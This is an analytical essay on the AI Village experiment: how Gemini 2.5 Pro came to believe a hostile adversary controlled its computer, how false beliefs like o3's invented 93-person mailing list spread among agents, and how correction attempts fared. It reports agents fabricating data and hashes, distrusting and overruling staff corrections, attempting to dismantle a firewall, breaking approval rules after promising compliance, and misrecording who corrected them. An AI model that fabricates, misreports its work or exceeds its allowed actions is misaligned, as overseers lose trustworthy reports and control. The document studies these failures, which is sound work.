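The last row gives the right answer for an agent whose failures are all misclicks that it would have made anyway. The likelihood ratio in that row is 1, so the agent's estimate stays the same however often it rereads its notes. An agent that counts each piece of evidence only once but overlooks its own bad aim still ends up at 78%, so most of the error in this example arises before memory has any effect. Counting the same evidence again from memory then raises the estimate to near certainty.

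During the September debates, staff told the agents to have "a very strong prior on operator error", meaning they should start by assuming a problem was their own fault. This only delays the opposite conclusion if an agent keeps misreading each new failure. Suppose it starts at odds of 1 to 99, or 1%, that the fault lies elsewhere. Counting five failures once raises that to 24%, but counting them again from memory raises it to 91%. Gemini needed an accurate idea of how often it misclicks.

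The example covers only whether the environment is broken. A belief in an adversary is harder to correct, because an adversary can choose to let some actions succeed. Each success should normally lower the agent's estimate of the odds that something is wrong. If the agent instead takes a working button as a trick, or 91 chess moves as proof of collapse, its estimate stays high.

### Would a fresh Gemini do the same?

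However, the main cause may be Gemini 2.5 Pro's own tendency to blame its surroundings and dramatise its troubles, rather than its memory. If so, a new copy with an empty memory would soon do the same. Tekofsky left the same question open about the merchandise competition.

There is decent evidence that some of the behaviour comes from the model itself. In the summer of 2025, other users saw Gemini berate itself in sessions unrelated to the Village. A developer's post on Google's forum, *Gemini-2.5-pro calls function again and again endlessly*, describes a program that worked with several OpenAI and xAI models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro kept calling the same function and never finished. An extra instruction fixed the problem for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for Pro. This is one developer's experience with one program, but it shows that the model can loop without months of accumulated memory.

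Gemini 3 Pro looks like even better evidence, although it shared a chat with Gemini 2.5 Pro and may have picked up its view of the Village there. It had no history of failing to sell T-shirts, yet within three weeks of joining it was helping to write the Atlas of Friction, and Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it came to see the Village as an adversary that "evolves specific resistances". Tekofsky, however, describes it as an agent that persists through setbacks without expressing distress. By June 2026 two later Google models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were in the Village and did not share Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief, possibly because they have a different disposition or are better at clicking.

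Memory alone can't explain the belief in an adversary either. The other agents used much the same memory system, and they also mistook their own errors for bugs. Some suspected staff of deceiving them. But none of the published accounts describes an agent outside the Gemini family that believed an intelligent enemy was working through its computer.

On 22 June the other agents persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro to give up its belief in a hostile adversary. This changed the contents of its memory but not the model. According to AI Village, the correction was still in its memory a week later, and Gemini had gone back to accepting the Village's goals. It still misclicked and blamed the software, and AI Village wrote that "everything is now a bug". It also kept repeating itself, and spent most of 24 June posting identical SOS messages about a text-encoding error while its computer was frozen, apparently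 because of a real fault this time, according to AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026).

This suggests that the habit of mistaking misclicks for bugs, and of repeating itself when blocked, is part of the model. The adversary, with its watch and its Manifesto, looks more like something this copy built up in its memory. The evidence for that second claim is weaker, because AI Digest reported in a later profile that the retraction did not last long. If the adversary came back after Gemini had rewritten its memory, the model's disposition must explain more of the belief than its memory alone would suggest.

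Experiments could separate the two. Researchers could run several fresh copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro through the same goals and count how many come to believe in an adversary. They could also give Gemini's memory file from mid-June to a fresh copy and to a model from another company. If both adopted the belief, the file would be enough to produce it. If only the Gemini copy did, the belief would depend on the model as well as the history.

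## How claims of a broken environment spread to other agents

No agent outside the Gemini family is recorded as sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro's belief in an enemy, but many shared its milder belief that the Village's software was broken. They may have picked this up from that model or reached it independently. An agent can accept another's factual claim, such as that a button doesn't work, without adopting the other's gloomy tone. It can also copy a behaviour, such as giving up, without accepting the claim or adopting the tone.

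### The list of 93 contacts

The best-documented false belief in the Village was about a mailing list, not broken software. In May and June 2025 the agents were writing an interactive story and planning an event in San Francisco where 100 people would celebrate it. The belief started when OpenAI's o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people for the event. The list never existed, but Tekofsky reports that every agent came to believe in it and lost more than eight hours to it.

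o3 told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look up the list, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93". An agent that came across this file would have seen the right name and no contacts, which looks more like a lost list than one that never existed. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover it. The Village was running for two hours a day, which accounts for the eight hours.

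o3 also reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). A hash is a fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents, so quoting one suggests that the file is at hand. But a language model can make up a hash as easily as any other string of characters.

Viewers could still write in the chat then, and several repeatedly told the agents that the list did not exist, but the agents kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the helpdesk. On 13 June, ten days after the date AI Digest gives for the search, Binksmith corrected a related memory that people had filled in the sign-up form and the responses had been lost. He told the agents that one of them had probably hallucinated this "and then you all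 recorded it to your memory". Three days later, Opus checked the form and found eight real sign-ups.

The organisers say this happened because o3 made things up more than the other agents did, and the others tended to take claims at face value and write them into memory. But the agents ignored an illustration for the story that Gemini emailed to all of them during the same project. AI Digest says it is still exploring why agents take up some messages and not others. One possibility is that the list was more useful, since 93 contacts would have helped a lot in filling a 100-person event.

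Neither account describes any of the four agents as distressed about the list. They shared a belief and searched pointlessly, but they seem to have stayed cheerful. The organisers removed o3 at the end of November, after it had spread invented information for months.

### Bugs with numbers

In the free week at the end of August 2025, Gemini announced that it would document the platform's "instabilities". Other agents joined in, classifying bugs and collecting evidence, according to AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to*. Kozobarich and Horwitz recount that Gemini led the others in documenting 26 bugs. They give no date, but it may have been the same week, because in September the agents were calling one fault "B-026", which would fit a list of that length.

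Some of the evidence was weak. On the last day of that week, o3 shared links to two screenshots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could open them, but four other agents could not. The agents called this "the most powerful, undeniable evidence of non-deterministic platform failure". The same thing would happen if the files had been shared by their owner with only some accounts.

On the third day of the debating tournament that followed, Adam Binksmith told the agents that almost all the bugs they had reported were their own misclicks or misunderstandings. They still spent much of the last two days testing and cataloguing bugs, and could not reproduce 48% of those they tested. Claude Opus 4.1 told the others, according to AI Digest, that this "strongly validates Adam's hypothesis", but the agents kept cataloguing bugs.

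About half of the tested claims (48%) failed the agents' own check, but the other 52% were not necessarily real bugs. Reproducing a bug only means that the same failure happened again. An agent that aims badly at a small button will probably miss it a second time, and another agent with the same weakness may miss it too. A claim that failed the check may also have described a real fault, such as a slow page, that was gone by the time anyone retested it.

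B-026 caused trouble in the next project, an experiment on human volunteers. The agents believed that links to their Google documents began returning 404 ("page not found") errors, sometimes within eight minutes and sometimes after 22 hours. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, they made six versions of one document to try to keep a working link. Three agents each created a sign-up form that the others could not open.

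A problem from June offers a simpler explanation. o3 kept sharing cut-off web addresses that led to 404 errors, until viewers taught the agents to paste links instead of typing them from memory. One wrong character in a long address is enough to cause the error. In September, an agent pointed out that a 404 meant "a bad URL, not a permissions problem". Zak, a staff member, later reminded the agents that most of their issues came from misusing the software. But when the agents tried to gather evidence about B-026 and couldn't open each other's evidence folder, they concluded that B-026 was blocking its own documentation.

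The number B-026 probably helped the claim spread. An agent that finds a dead link can file it under B-026 without asking what caused it, and each new case makes B-026 look better established. The number also helps trace the spread, because an agent can find a dead link by itself but can only have learned to call it B-026 from other agents. So even if each agent made its own mistakes, they shared at least the label and the explanation that came with it.

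Tekofsky goes further and says that Gemini's claims of broken interfaces led other agents to doubt their own computers. Tekofsky, one of the organisers, had access to all the logs but gives no example.

### How four reports can be worth one

When four agents report the same bug, a fifth has good reason to believe it exists if they each found it separately, but if three are only repeating the first, their reports add little evidence.

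Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an agent starts with the same odds as in the misclick example, 1 to 9 (10%) that the bug is real, and that a report is three times as likely if the bug is real than if it isn't. One report triples the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. An agent that treats four reports as independent triples the odds four times, to 81 to 9, or 90%. If the last three reports only repeated the first, the probability should have stayed at 25%.

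An agent that repeats a claim adds evidence for it only if the agent would have been less likely to repeat the claim had it been false. An agent that repeats whatever it reads therefore adds no evidence. One that tries the button on its own computer and reports the result adds some, though less if it is prone to the same misclick.

The agent that started the claim can also be misled when other agents repeat it. Tekofsky writes that when o3 couldn't find real data, it would make up plausible placeholder data and then forget it was fake. By the time o3 saw three other agents looking for the list of 93 contacts, it may have had no record of inventing the list, and their search would have looked like confirmation.

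### When the group overruled the staff

The agents usually accept corrections from people, but Kozobarich describes a case in which they did not. They hallucinated a document and spent a day searching for it. When people told them it did not exist, they decided that the people were gaslighting them. Their logs showed them searching for the document and discussing it, but this was not evidence that it had existed. Later, a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a history of the Village in which it praised the agents because they "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

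Kozobarich doesn't name the document, but it may have been the "Environment Matrix", a spreadsheet that o3 spent much of August 2025 trying to find in its browser history. On 28 August, staff told o3 that the sheet "never existed". o3 responded by creating a new one, with "Reconstructed" in the title, for the team to fill in from memory. AI Digest's summary of that week doesn't mention gaslighting, so the match is uncertain. If the match is right, the event happened three months before the historian's own model came out, and the historian had learned of the grievance from what others had written.

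The agents may also have been less deluded than the story suggests. AI Digest reports that on 15 August o3 "created an environment matrix" of the agents' browser settings while they were investigating a fault. That could have been a table in a chat message rather than a spreadsheet, or the model that wrote the summary may have repeated o3's claim without checking it. But if some version existed, the staff's denial was at least misleading.

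Kozobarich and Horwitz add that at various times agents accused staff of gaslighting them or of committing the "blame the user" fallacy. Once, the agents convinced themselves that staff had not spoken to them for two months. This was almost certainly false, because staff were posting a new goal every one to four weeks. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe this attitude as a siege mentality. If so, the agents shared some hostility as well as a factual error, and this is the closest the published accounts come to describing a mood that spread between agents. But they do not date these episodes, quote the messages at length or say how many agents joined in.

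A case from August 2026 is much better documented, and Gemini did not start it. Claude Opus 4.6 had taken out a loan in mana, the currency of the prediction market Manifold Markets. On 6 August someone broke into its account and sent most of its mana away, and other users then pressed Opus 4.6 to repay what it owed. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, reconstructs what followed from time-stamped recordings. At 3:24 pm GLM-5.2, an agent whose goal was to look after the others' well-being, concluded that Opus 4.6 was facing a "coordinated 3-party pressure campaign" and warned the chat. At 3:57 pm Opus 4.6 rewrote a memory entry about ignoring spam to read "IGNORE ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it refused to repay the loan even if someone gave it the full amount.

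Claude Opus 4.5 had relayed a request to send the mana. The next day it found its message, which was authentic but contradicted the group's story so sharply that Opus 4.5 concluded someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 agreed.

floomf2653 thinks GLM-5.2's warning led to the refusal. The timing and the shared wording make that plausible, though the break-in alone might have made Opus 4.6 defensive, and people really were putting pressure on it. Opus 4.6 became stubborn, but floomf2653 doesn't describe it as despairing.

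### Did the Claude agents stop trying?

Kozobarich and Horwitz go further, saying that the Geminis' confident technical jargon gradually drew in the Claude agents, which they regard as the Village's most stable and trusting residents, until the Claudes showed "a form of learned helplessness". The term usually describes someone who stops trying after repeated failure. In their account, the Claudes stopped attempting tasks they could have done because other agents had convinced them that the environment was broken.

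They support this with a general description and one piece of jargon, "The Phantom Edit Desynchronization", but don't name a Claude that gave up, a task it abandoned or a date. They have watched the Village for many hours, so the claim is worth checking in the logs, but they haven't shown it to be true, and they call their own article "far from a rigorous or scientific document".

The closest dated example is a false belief about permissions rather than a fault. By February 2026 the agents widely believed that only administrators could switch on GitHub Pages, a service for publishing websites. They had written a 16,500-line handbook and were waiting for permission to publish it. On day 324 Claude Opus 4.6 found that a project's creator could switch the service on, and Binksmith confirmed this in a comment. Opus published the handbook immediately and then spent hours removing the error from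 18 of its files, AI Digest reports. A shared belief had kept the agents from doing something within their power, as Kozobarich and Horwitz describe. But they recovered as soon as they learned the truth, and the account gives no sign that they had lost heart.

Kozobarich also reports that stopping can spread. Once one agent announces that it is wrapping up for the day, others do the same. They could be imitating it, but the agents also work the same hours, so some would finish at about the same time anyway.

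Agents that believed they had hit bugs often kept working. In the August week of bug reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet thought Google Docs had corrupted one of its articles, so it moved to another editor and finished all eight articles of its newsletter. AI Digest reports that in the December chess tournament, most agents stopped clicking and wrote programs to play through the site's data interface. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew, but no Claude model followed it in these accounts.

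### Faulty tools, similar weaknesses and deference

Several agents can report the same fault without influencing each other if the fault is real. In August 2025, Gemini and Claude Opus 4 could not type in a Google form, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. The agents traced this to a version of the Firefox browser that Sonnet wasn't using, and AI Digest accepts their diagnosis in its summary. For the two days before that, the agents could not open the form and blamed Google, but o3 had probably been sharing the wrong link. Zak found the right one and pasted it into the chat. An outsider who saw only the agents' complaints could not have told the real fault from the mistake.

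Agents could also have made similar complaints because they had similar weaknesses. All the agents of 2025 had trouble operating a screen, so each could have come to blame the software independently. Claude Opus 4.1 had been in the Village for about a week when it declared that 13 Sudoku puzzles in a row were faulty. Other agents were reporting bugs at the time, which may have encouraged it, but it seems to have reached this conclusion on its own. In the autumn, o3 admitted to blaming "platform bugs" by reflex before trying simpler checks, according to AI Digest. Binksmith told the agents in December that the two Gemini agents were particularly prone to this, which suggests a cause in their shared training. AI Digest's record of both cataloguing "friction" in the same week is therefore poor evidence that one got the idea from the other.

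Claims can also spread through ordinary deference to a confident speaker. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes a case from that November that involved no broken computers or despair. Claude Opus 4.5 told the chat that it had replied to a comment on its blog. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly thought the comment was on its own blog, could not find it there, and announced a "FOURTH FALSE COMPLETION". Within three minutes, Opus was wondering whether it had hallucinated its reply. It checked the website, misread it, concluded that it had hallucinated the reply, and published an essay about its own gullibility. A reader then pointed out that the reply had been there all along.

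Claude Sonnet 4.5 later had a similar effect on a larger group. During a game with secret saboteurs, it posted a message revealing that it was one, then denied posting it. Another agent produced timestamped logs. According to Kozobarich, others still began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. In both cases a confident agent talked others out of a true belief. Gemini's claims about bugs may also have spread because it sounded confident, rather than because its gloom was especially persuasive.

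Agents in the Village also agree to almost all of each other's requests. According to Gemini's AI Digest profile, other agents agreed to 97% of the 155 requests it made, and it agreed to 96% of the 450 they made. These are requests for work, not factual claims, but they suggest that the others treated Gemini much as it treated them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet said during the agents' therapy week that it put "team harmony and consensus" ahead of solving problems directly.

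Agents do not always defer to another agent's claim that something is wrong, however. In June 2026, some of the agents had been reading about Gemini's unbroken watch for weeks, but when staff asked them all to help it, they told it that there was no adversary. The staff's message gave them a strong hint by calling Gemini "struggling" and asking the others to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real", but they had evidently not adopted the belief before then either. In the saboteur game, the agents even rejected a true report. The copy of Opus 4.5 that runs in a different scaffold reported a technical failure, and they voted it out. Staff confirmed the next day that the failure was real, but the agents let the vote stand, and one recorded in its memory that the copy had been "falsely claiming platform issues".

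The most likely account combines these explanations. The agents made their own errors and met a few real faults, and they were inclined to accept the group's explanation that the environment was broken. Comparing them with agents working alone could show how much the group contributed. Tekofsky says the organisers have run a few Village goals with a single agent, which was typically about as effective as the whole Village, but does not say whether that agent blamed the software less.

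### Whether the mood spread

None of the organisers' or observers' accounts records an agent other than Gemini posting its own plea. Opus and Sonnet did pass on Gemini's requests for help in June 2025. Looking back in *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident* (August 2026), the organisers wrote of "memes spreading socially" among the agents, but described only Gemini 2.5 Pro as having entered a state of despair.

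The published accounts show that beliefs spread, along with some behaviours such as searching for a lost list or cataloguing bugs, but they do not show that despair did. Kozobarich and Horwitz write that "paranoid worldviews are contagious", but their examples are mostly beliefs about bugs and staff. Gemini 3 Pro is the agent closest in tone to Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because of its training.

The organisers and observers pick out striking episodes, so they would probably have reported a second "trapped AI" message. They could more easily have missed a gradual change in tone. A researcher could check for one by scoring the Village's chat messages for distress language and testing whether other agents used more of it after Gemini did. The test would need to account for real faults and scaffold changes, since either could make several agents complain at once.

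## What happened when people and other agents tried to correct the belief

After staff restarted Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer and talked to it in July 2025, it listed its shirt for sale but kept blaming the software. Three larger attempts to change its mind followed over the next year: a week when the agents gave each other "therapy", a blunt message from staff, and a day when the whole Village set out to help it. We can compare Gemini before and after each attempt, but nobody ran a second copy of Gemini without the help.

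Such comparisons tend to make the help look more effective than it was. Tekofsky writes that from July to September 2025, apart from setting goals, staff stepped in only when agents seemed to give up or hit technical trouble they could not get past. An agent whose troubles come and go will usually do better after its worst days, with or without help.

### The therapy week

On 29 September 2025 (day 181), the agents were given the goal of helping each other overcome their recurring problems. OpenAI's o3 proposed that each agent name a recurring problem, a nudge the others could give it, and a strength to rely on. The agents set out to collect the answers in a shared "Mutual-Aid Playbook", AI Digest reports.

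Gemini said it had focused on diagnosing platform bugs when it should have been working around them. It was conceding less than it seems, because it still assumed the bugs were real. Grok 4, a model from xAI, said it kept retrying workarounds.

Within 90 minutes Grok was pressing the Enter key repeatedly, more than 20 times in all, and failing the same way each time. Claude Opus 4.1 told it that it was stuck and gave it the coordinates of a "Go" button to click instead. Grok stopped about three minutes later and called the episode "a classic persistence loop". It repeated the pattern dozens more times over the following days. Grok had described its habit accurately that same day, but it still needed another agent to point out when it was happening.

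Gemini responded to the same kind of prompting. On day 182 it posted eleven times in 17 minutes that it was waiting for GPT-5, until Opus 4.1 asked Gemini what simple action it could take instead. Gemini thanked Opus and stopped immediately.

By day 184 the agents had agreed on a "2-action rule" of trying something else immediately when the same action fails twice with the same result. The rule suits an agent that misclicks, because the agent can switch to a keyboard shortcut without working out whether the button or its own aim is at fault. But since the rule doesn't require the agent to find the cause, an agent can follow it and still believe that the button is broken.

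That day Gemini stayed silent for over 100 minutes, and on day 185 for over 175. The Village ran for three hours a day, so the longer silence took up nearly the whole session. AI Digest's summary calls that silence "productive", but the summary is based on the chat, where an agent that had stopped working would have looked the same. Gemini also posted a few times to say that it was "waiting silently".

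The therapy therefore changed how often Gemini posted, but there is little sign that it changed Gemini's beliefs about the platform. The following week, the agents were again fighting supposed platform bugs that were mostly their own mistakes, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025). Gemini also went back to waiting. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that during the goal to reduce global poverty, which began on 20 October, it appointed itself coordinator and told another agent, "I will wait until you take responsibility and fix it".

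The playbook was poorly placed to prevent this because agents see a shared document only if they choose to open it, while their memory files are in every prompt they receive. The agents also corrupted the playbook by editing it simultaneously, and lost and restored it several times. Opus 4.1 seems to have had more success by watching the chat and speaking up, which helped for as long as it kept doing so.

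### The "Great Misinterpretation"

On 9 December 2025 (day 252), Binksmith told the agents that the vast majority of their computers' odd behaviour came from their own accidental inputs. This went further than staff's general warnings about operator error in September. Binksmith also singled out the two Gemini agents, which were then compiling their "Atlas of Friction".

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the correction immediately. In the reply that AI Digest quotes, it said that it had built the atlas on "a series of misinterpretations" and that documenting friction was a waste of time. It did not ask for evidence or test any of the bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz found that Gemini named the event "The Day 252 Operational Reset: The Great Misinterpretation" in its memory. It recorded that the message had "fundamentally invalidated my entire operational framework" and that the failures it had named were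 "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes".

This entry was accurate, and it was in the file that Gemini reads at the start of every session. Yet by 19 December Gemini was accusing the helpdesk of ignoring "game-breaking bugs" in the chess tournament, possibly because the entry described a past mistake. It recorded that the Atlas of Friction was wrong, but the atlas didn't include a chess piece that would not move on an unfamiliar website. Gemini would have had to apply the lesson to each new failure, when nothing on the screen showed that it had misclicked.

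Gemini 3 Pro was harder to convince. It asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs, which was more sensible than agreeing immediately, since the attempt could have shown that Binksmith was wrong. The bugs did not reappear. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote in its memory that it had debunked them itself through rigorous testing, without mentioning Binksmith's message. It also wrote a "User Guide to a Stable Reality", whose laws included "The environment is stable. We are clumsy."

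The conclusion Gemini 3 Pro saved was right, but the history it saved was wrong, which could matter later. The next time staff told it that a bug was its own error, its memory would contain a record of its skill at telling bugs from mistakes but no record that staff had been right before. Its new law also did not keep it from odd explanations for long. According to Tekofsky, while playing chess, apparently in the tournament a week later, it seemed to think that a human was operating its computer and was slowing down because they needed coffee.

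### Fifteen agents and one computer

By June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone from blaming bugs to blaming the hostile adversary described in its Manifesto. In the week of 15 June the other agents in its room completed 16 different games, while Gemini completed none. AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026) quotes it calling their pursuit of wins "a dangerous distraction" and announcing, apparently by its own count, its "forty-second consecutive, documented replication of systemic attacks".

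On Monday 22 June (day 447), staff made helping Gemini the goal of the entire Village. Their message, which AI Digest reproduces, also gave the other agents a web address where they could see and control Gemini's computer when it asked them to. This let them check whether a fault that Gemini reported was real, which they had been unable to do in 2025.

Fifteen agents appeared in the chat, and Gemini asked them to help it get past a "system-level network blockade". It had been searching the web for a program to edit iptables, the firewall rules on a Linux computer. The search returned results, which was evidence that the network was working, but Gemini concluded that it had "bypassed the network blockade" and that the adversary's filter was "clearly keyword-based".

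AI Village lists the other agents' varied responses in order. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were the first to suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro might be wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved to take over Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer without asking, then concluded that it was suffering from a "game-induced delusion" and decided to calm things down first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed to dismantle its firewall, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 urged it not to. Claude Haiku 4.5 used therapeutic language, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 waited half a minute and then told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was imagining the problem. Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested playing a game instead, and Opus 4.7 agreed. GPT-5.1 didn't want to lose its progress in the game it was playing.

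Opus 4.8 then noticed that they were ganging up on Gemini and proposed that everyone wait for it to answer. Carrigan, in *When LLMs give each other therapy*, was most struck by how the Claude models got Gemini to state its assumption, which let them examine it together.

Gemini answered that it would prove its case with Firestarter, a firewall tool that its developers abandoned in 2005. GPT-5.2 offered to watch but refused to touch the firewall, and Opus 4.8 also advised against it. Gemini agreed that going straight to Firestarter would be "unscientific and potentially uncooperative".

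The agents proposed two tests instead. One used curl, a command that fetches a web address and prints what comes back. The other used the system's software installer in a mode that simulates an installation, including finding every component it needs, without changing anything. Both suited Gemini because it could type them in a terminal and read the results as text, without having to click buttons it might miss.

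Both commands worked. Meanwhile GPT-5.4, which was connected to Gemini's computer, found that Hyphanet's download page loaded normally. Opus 4.6 explained that the blocked connections Firestarter listed were on ports 21, 22 and 113, where firewalls routinely block incoming traffic. Gemini wrote that the tests "conclusively" disproved the blockade, and added, "I am formally retracting my 'hostile adversary' framework."

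AI Village reports that this took nine minutes, while AI Digest's summary gives about three hours. The shorter figure runs to the retraction, and the longer one also covers installing Hyphanet and publishing on it. Nine minutes fits the timestamps if it is counted from the start of the agents' day rather than from the staff message at 16:00. The agents worked four hours a day, and one had written the week before that their day ended at 2 pm Pacific time, so it would have begun at 17:00 UTC, the time zone the timestamps appear to use. The agents were still reasoning with Gemini at 17:04, and a retraction at about 17:09 fits well with the next event on record, the Hyphanet installer running cleanly at 17:21.

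In the meantime, several agents typed into Gemini's terminal at once, so the command "mkdir", which creates a folder, came out as "2kdir". GPT-5.2 apologised for stray keystrokes, and Opus 4.7 insisted that everyone except one designated typist stop typing.

This was especially awkward for Gemini, because minutes earlier it had believed that an intelligent enemy was working through its computer, and now its terminal was filling with text it had not typed. Neither account describes Gemini blaming the adversary for the text. That is some evidence that the retraction had changed how Gemini interpreted new events, although it also knew that the others were connected.

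Hyphanet, the network Gemini had chosen for the Manifesto, was running by 17:36. Gemini used it to publish "A New Doctrine", a page documenting its retraction. Not all of the help Gemini received supported the retraction. DeepSeek-V3.2 offered its educational games about censorship about forty times, and also offered to write Gemini "a manifesto about The Unbroken Watch", until Sonnet 4.6 objected.

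### From the retraction to November 2026

The correction stayed in Gemini's memory for at least a week. AI Village's account of 3 July describes Gemini as "in a better mood" but no better at achieving the Village's goals.

The computer freeze on 24 June was an early test of the correction. Gemini again sent repeated SOS messages, but it complained of an encoding error rather than an attack, and apparently did not blame an enemy this time. AI Digest reports that GPT-5.2 passed the messages on to staff and a staff member came to help.

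In its profile of Gemini, last updated in November 2026, AI Digest writes that the retraction "didn't hold for long", but not when it failed or what Gemini then believed. If Gemini came to believe in the adversary again, it was probably after the check at the end of June, but AI Digest doesn't mention an adversary in its long summary of 6 July to 6 November. There is also no adversary in the part of Gemini's memory shown in the profile, where Gemini blames its own "initial overconfidence" for four failed attempts to change shared code. Most likely, Gemini kept blaming its tools but rarely blamed an adversary. Its memory entries from July would show whether this is right.

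Gemini did have smaller false alarms, but it dropped each claim, and none grew into a theory with a manifesto. It announced that someone had published an "unauthorized" fake serial, but the serial was its own work. Twice it misread a list and thought that all its code repositories had vanished. In late October it looked for its chat-posting tool among the programs installed on its computer and decided that the tool was missing. Claude Fable 5 explained that the tool was part of the scaffold, and Gemini called this "a revelation".

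Gemini's work had also changed. From 6 July each agent had its own goal, and Gemini's was to write a web serial. Opus 4.8, whose goal was to help the others reach theirs, became its publisher. Gemini wrote several serials, one of which ran past chapter 4,800, and then a collection of more than 4,600 poems in about ten days. The quality is doubtful, since Gemini rewrote one poem, "The Financier", at least 23 times, and Opus regularly caught duplicate titles.

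Gemini had trouble clicking accurately, so writing was much easier for it. The work was mostly producing text, and Opus handled the websites. When Gemini's command line failed for days in early September, it pasted whole manuscripts into the chat and Opus published them. A year earlier, trouble with its tools had led it to plead with strangers for help. Gemini's steadier tone from July onwards may therefore be due as much to easier work and a patient colleague as to anything that happened on 22 June.

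In early November, Nervli, a human artist who worked with Gemini, told it that its model might really be retired. Gemini wrote a serene farewell. When the report proved false, it wrote a grateful note in which it said, "I had made peace with my own erasure." Gemini had despaired over an unpublished T-shirt but was calm about its own supposed end, so the tone of its messages is a poor guide to what was at stake. It may simply have known how a farewell should sound, since it had read many last letters and had just spent four months writing fiction and verse.

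From 11 November, Gemini worked on a census of the world's AI agents, a project with strict rules about who could approve changes. GPT-6 Astra ordered it several times to stop approving work that nobody had assigned to it. Each time Gemini promised "disciplined, silent inaction", and then it acted on a publishing command meant for another agent. It also reported that the site's search was "completely broken", then conceded that its test was flawed.

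### What did the work

The attempts differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to credit any one ingredient.

| | Therapy week | Message of day 252 | 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence put to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its own repeated messages | Staff's word | Tests on its own computer |
| Source of pressure | Other agents, mainly Opus 4.1 | One staff member | Staff and over a dozen agents |
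| Goal | New | Unchanged | New |
| Correction in memory | Not known | Yes | Yes |
| How long the change lasted | Waiting messages back within a month | At most ten days | At least a week |

The June correction may not have outlasted the one in December, since "at most ten days" and "at least a week" in the bottom row could be the same length of time. The corrections also had different targets. In December, Binksmith tried to correct the general habit of blaming the software, but the habit soon came back. In June, the agents argued against one specific belief, and Gemini gave it up but kept the habit.

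Something that happened on the morning of the June retraction almost certainly caused it. Gemini had been keeping its watch for weeks. If the belief had been going to end by itself at a random point in the next two working weeks, which at four hours a day come to 2,400 minutes, the probability of its ending in the first nine minutes would have been about 0.4%. The new memory entry can't have been the cause, because Gemini wrote it to record the retraction. But the entry could carry the correction into later sessions, where Gemini would otherwise have found only its old notes about the enemy.

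The successful tests were strong evidence against a blockade but much weaker evidence against an adversary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemini was 99% sure of a blockade, and that each test had a 5% chance of working if there was one and a 95% chance if there wasn't. If the tests are independent, two successes lower the odds of a blockade from 99:1 to 99:361, a probability of about 22%. Now suppose that Gemini was also 99% sure of an adversary, and that a cunning one would let each test through half the time. The same two successes leave that belief at about 96%. By this reckoning, Gemini was right to stop believing in the blockade, but the tests fell well short of justifying its decision to stop believing in the adversary too.

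Working connections had not persuaded Gemini before, either. It had explained away its own successful web search that morning. The difference may be that the other agents had proposed curl and the installer as fair tests before anyone saw the results, which made it harder to call a success a trick. Social pressure and evidence probably worked together, with the group talking Gemini into running the tests and the results giving it a respectable reason to change its mind. This fits the two reasons Gemini gave for putting Firestarter aside, that sticking with it would be unscientific and uncooperative.

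The changed goal may also have helped. Gemini had wanted to install Hyphanet, and the agents helped it do so. Once the installation succeeded, it no longer had a failure to blame on an enemy.

### Whether Gemini was only complying

A sceptic could say that Gemini's retractions show only that it agrees with whoever is speaking, and a good deal of evidence supports this. On day 252 it gave up beliefs it had held for months because of one message. It agrees to nearly all the requests other agents make, and by AI Digest's count it follows through on 88% of them. It accepted the false report of its retirement as readily as it had accepted true corrections, and in November it kept promising to obey rules that it then broke.

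But Gemini does not always give in. It argued with the helpdesk in December, and on 22 June it kept its position while one agent after another told it that it was wrong. According to AI Village, its published reasoning from that time shows it choosing the most "hesitant" agents to work with, which looks like a search for allies. It retracted only after the tests, later than an agent that simply agreed with the last speaker would have.

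Gemini's behaviour after the retraction is better evidence of whether it had changed its mind than the reasons it gave or the correction's survival in its memory. It took up the Village's goals again, and when its computer froze two days later, it reported a fault and left out the adversary without being prompted. The reasons it gave are weaker evidence because the others had already told it which tests ought to count, and a compliant agent could have repeated that back to them. The correction could have survived in memory either way, since the scaffold keeps entries by default, whether the agent wrote them from conviction or out of politeness.

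Compliance therefore seems to explain most of the December reversal and only part of the one in June. A direct test would be to tell Gemini, shortly after such a retraction and without evidence, that the blockade had been real all along. Gemini should run curl again if the tests had persuaded it, or go back to its watch if it had merely complied. DeepSeek's offer of a new manifesto happened to come close to this test. Gemini published two of DeepSeek's games that day and, as far as AI Digest's account shows, no manifesto. But Sonnet 4.6 had spoken against the idea, so Gemini may have just been agreeing with Sonnet.

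## What the Village's logs can and cannot show about an agent's state

The only evidence of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its mind on 22 June 2026 is its chat messages, memory file, published reasoning and later actions, which sometimes contradict each other. An agent's "state" here means whatever makes it likely to keep writing and acting in a certain way, such as a settled belief that its computer is broken. In Thing of Things, Tekofsky explains that calling o3 manipulative describes only how it comes across to an outside observer and makes no claim about what it experiences. "Despair" should likewise be read as a description of how an agent comes across.

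### What each record is evidence of

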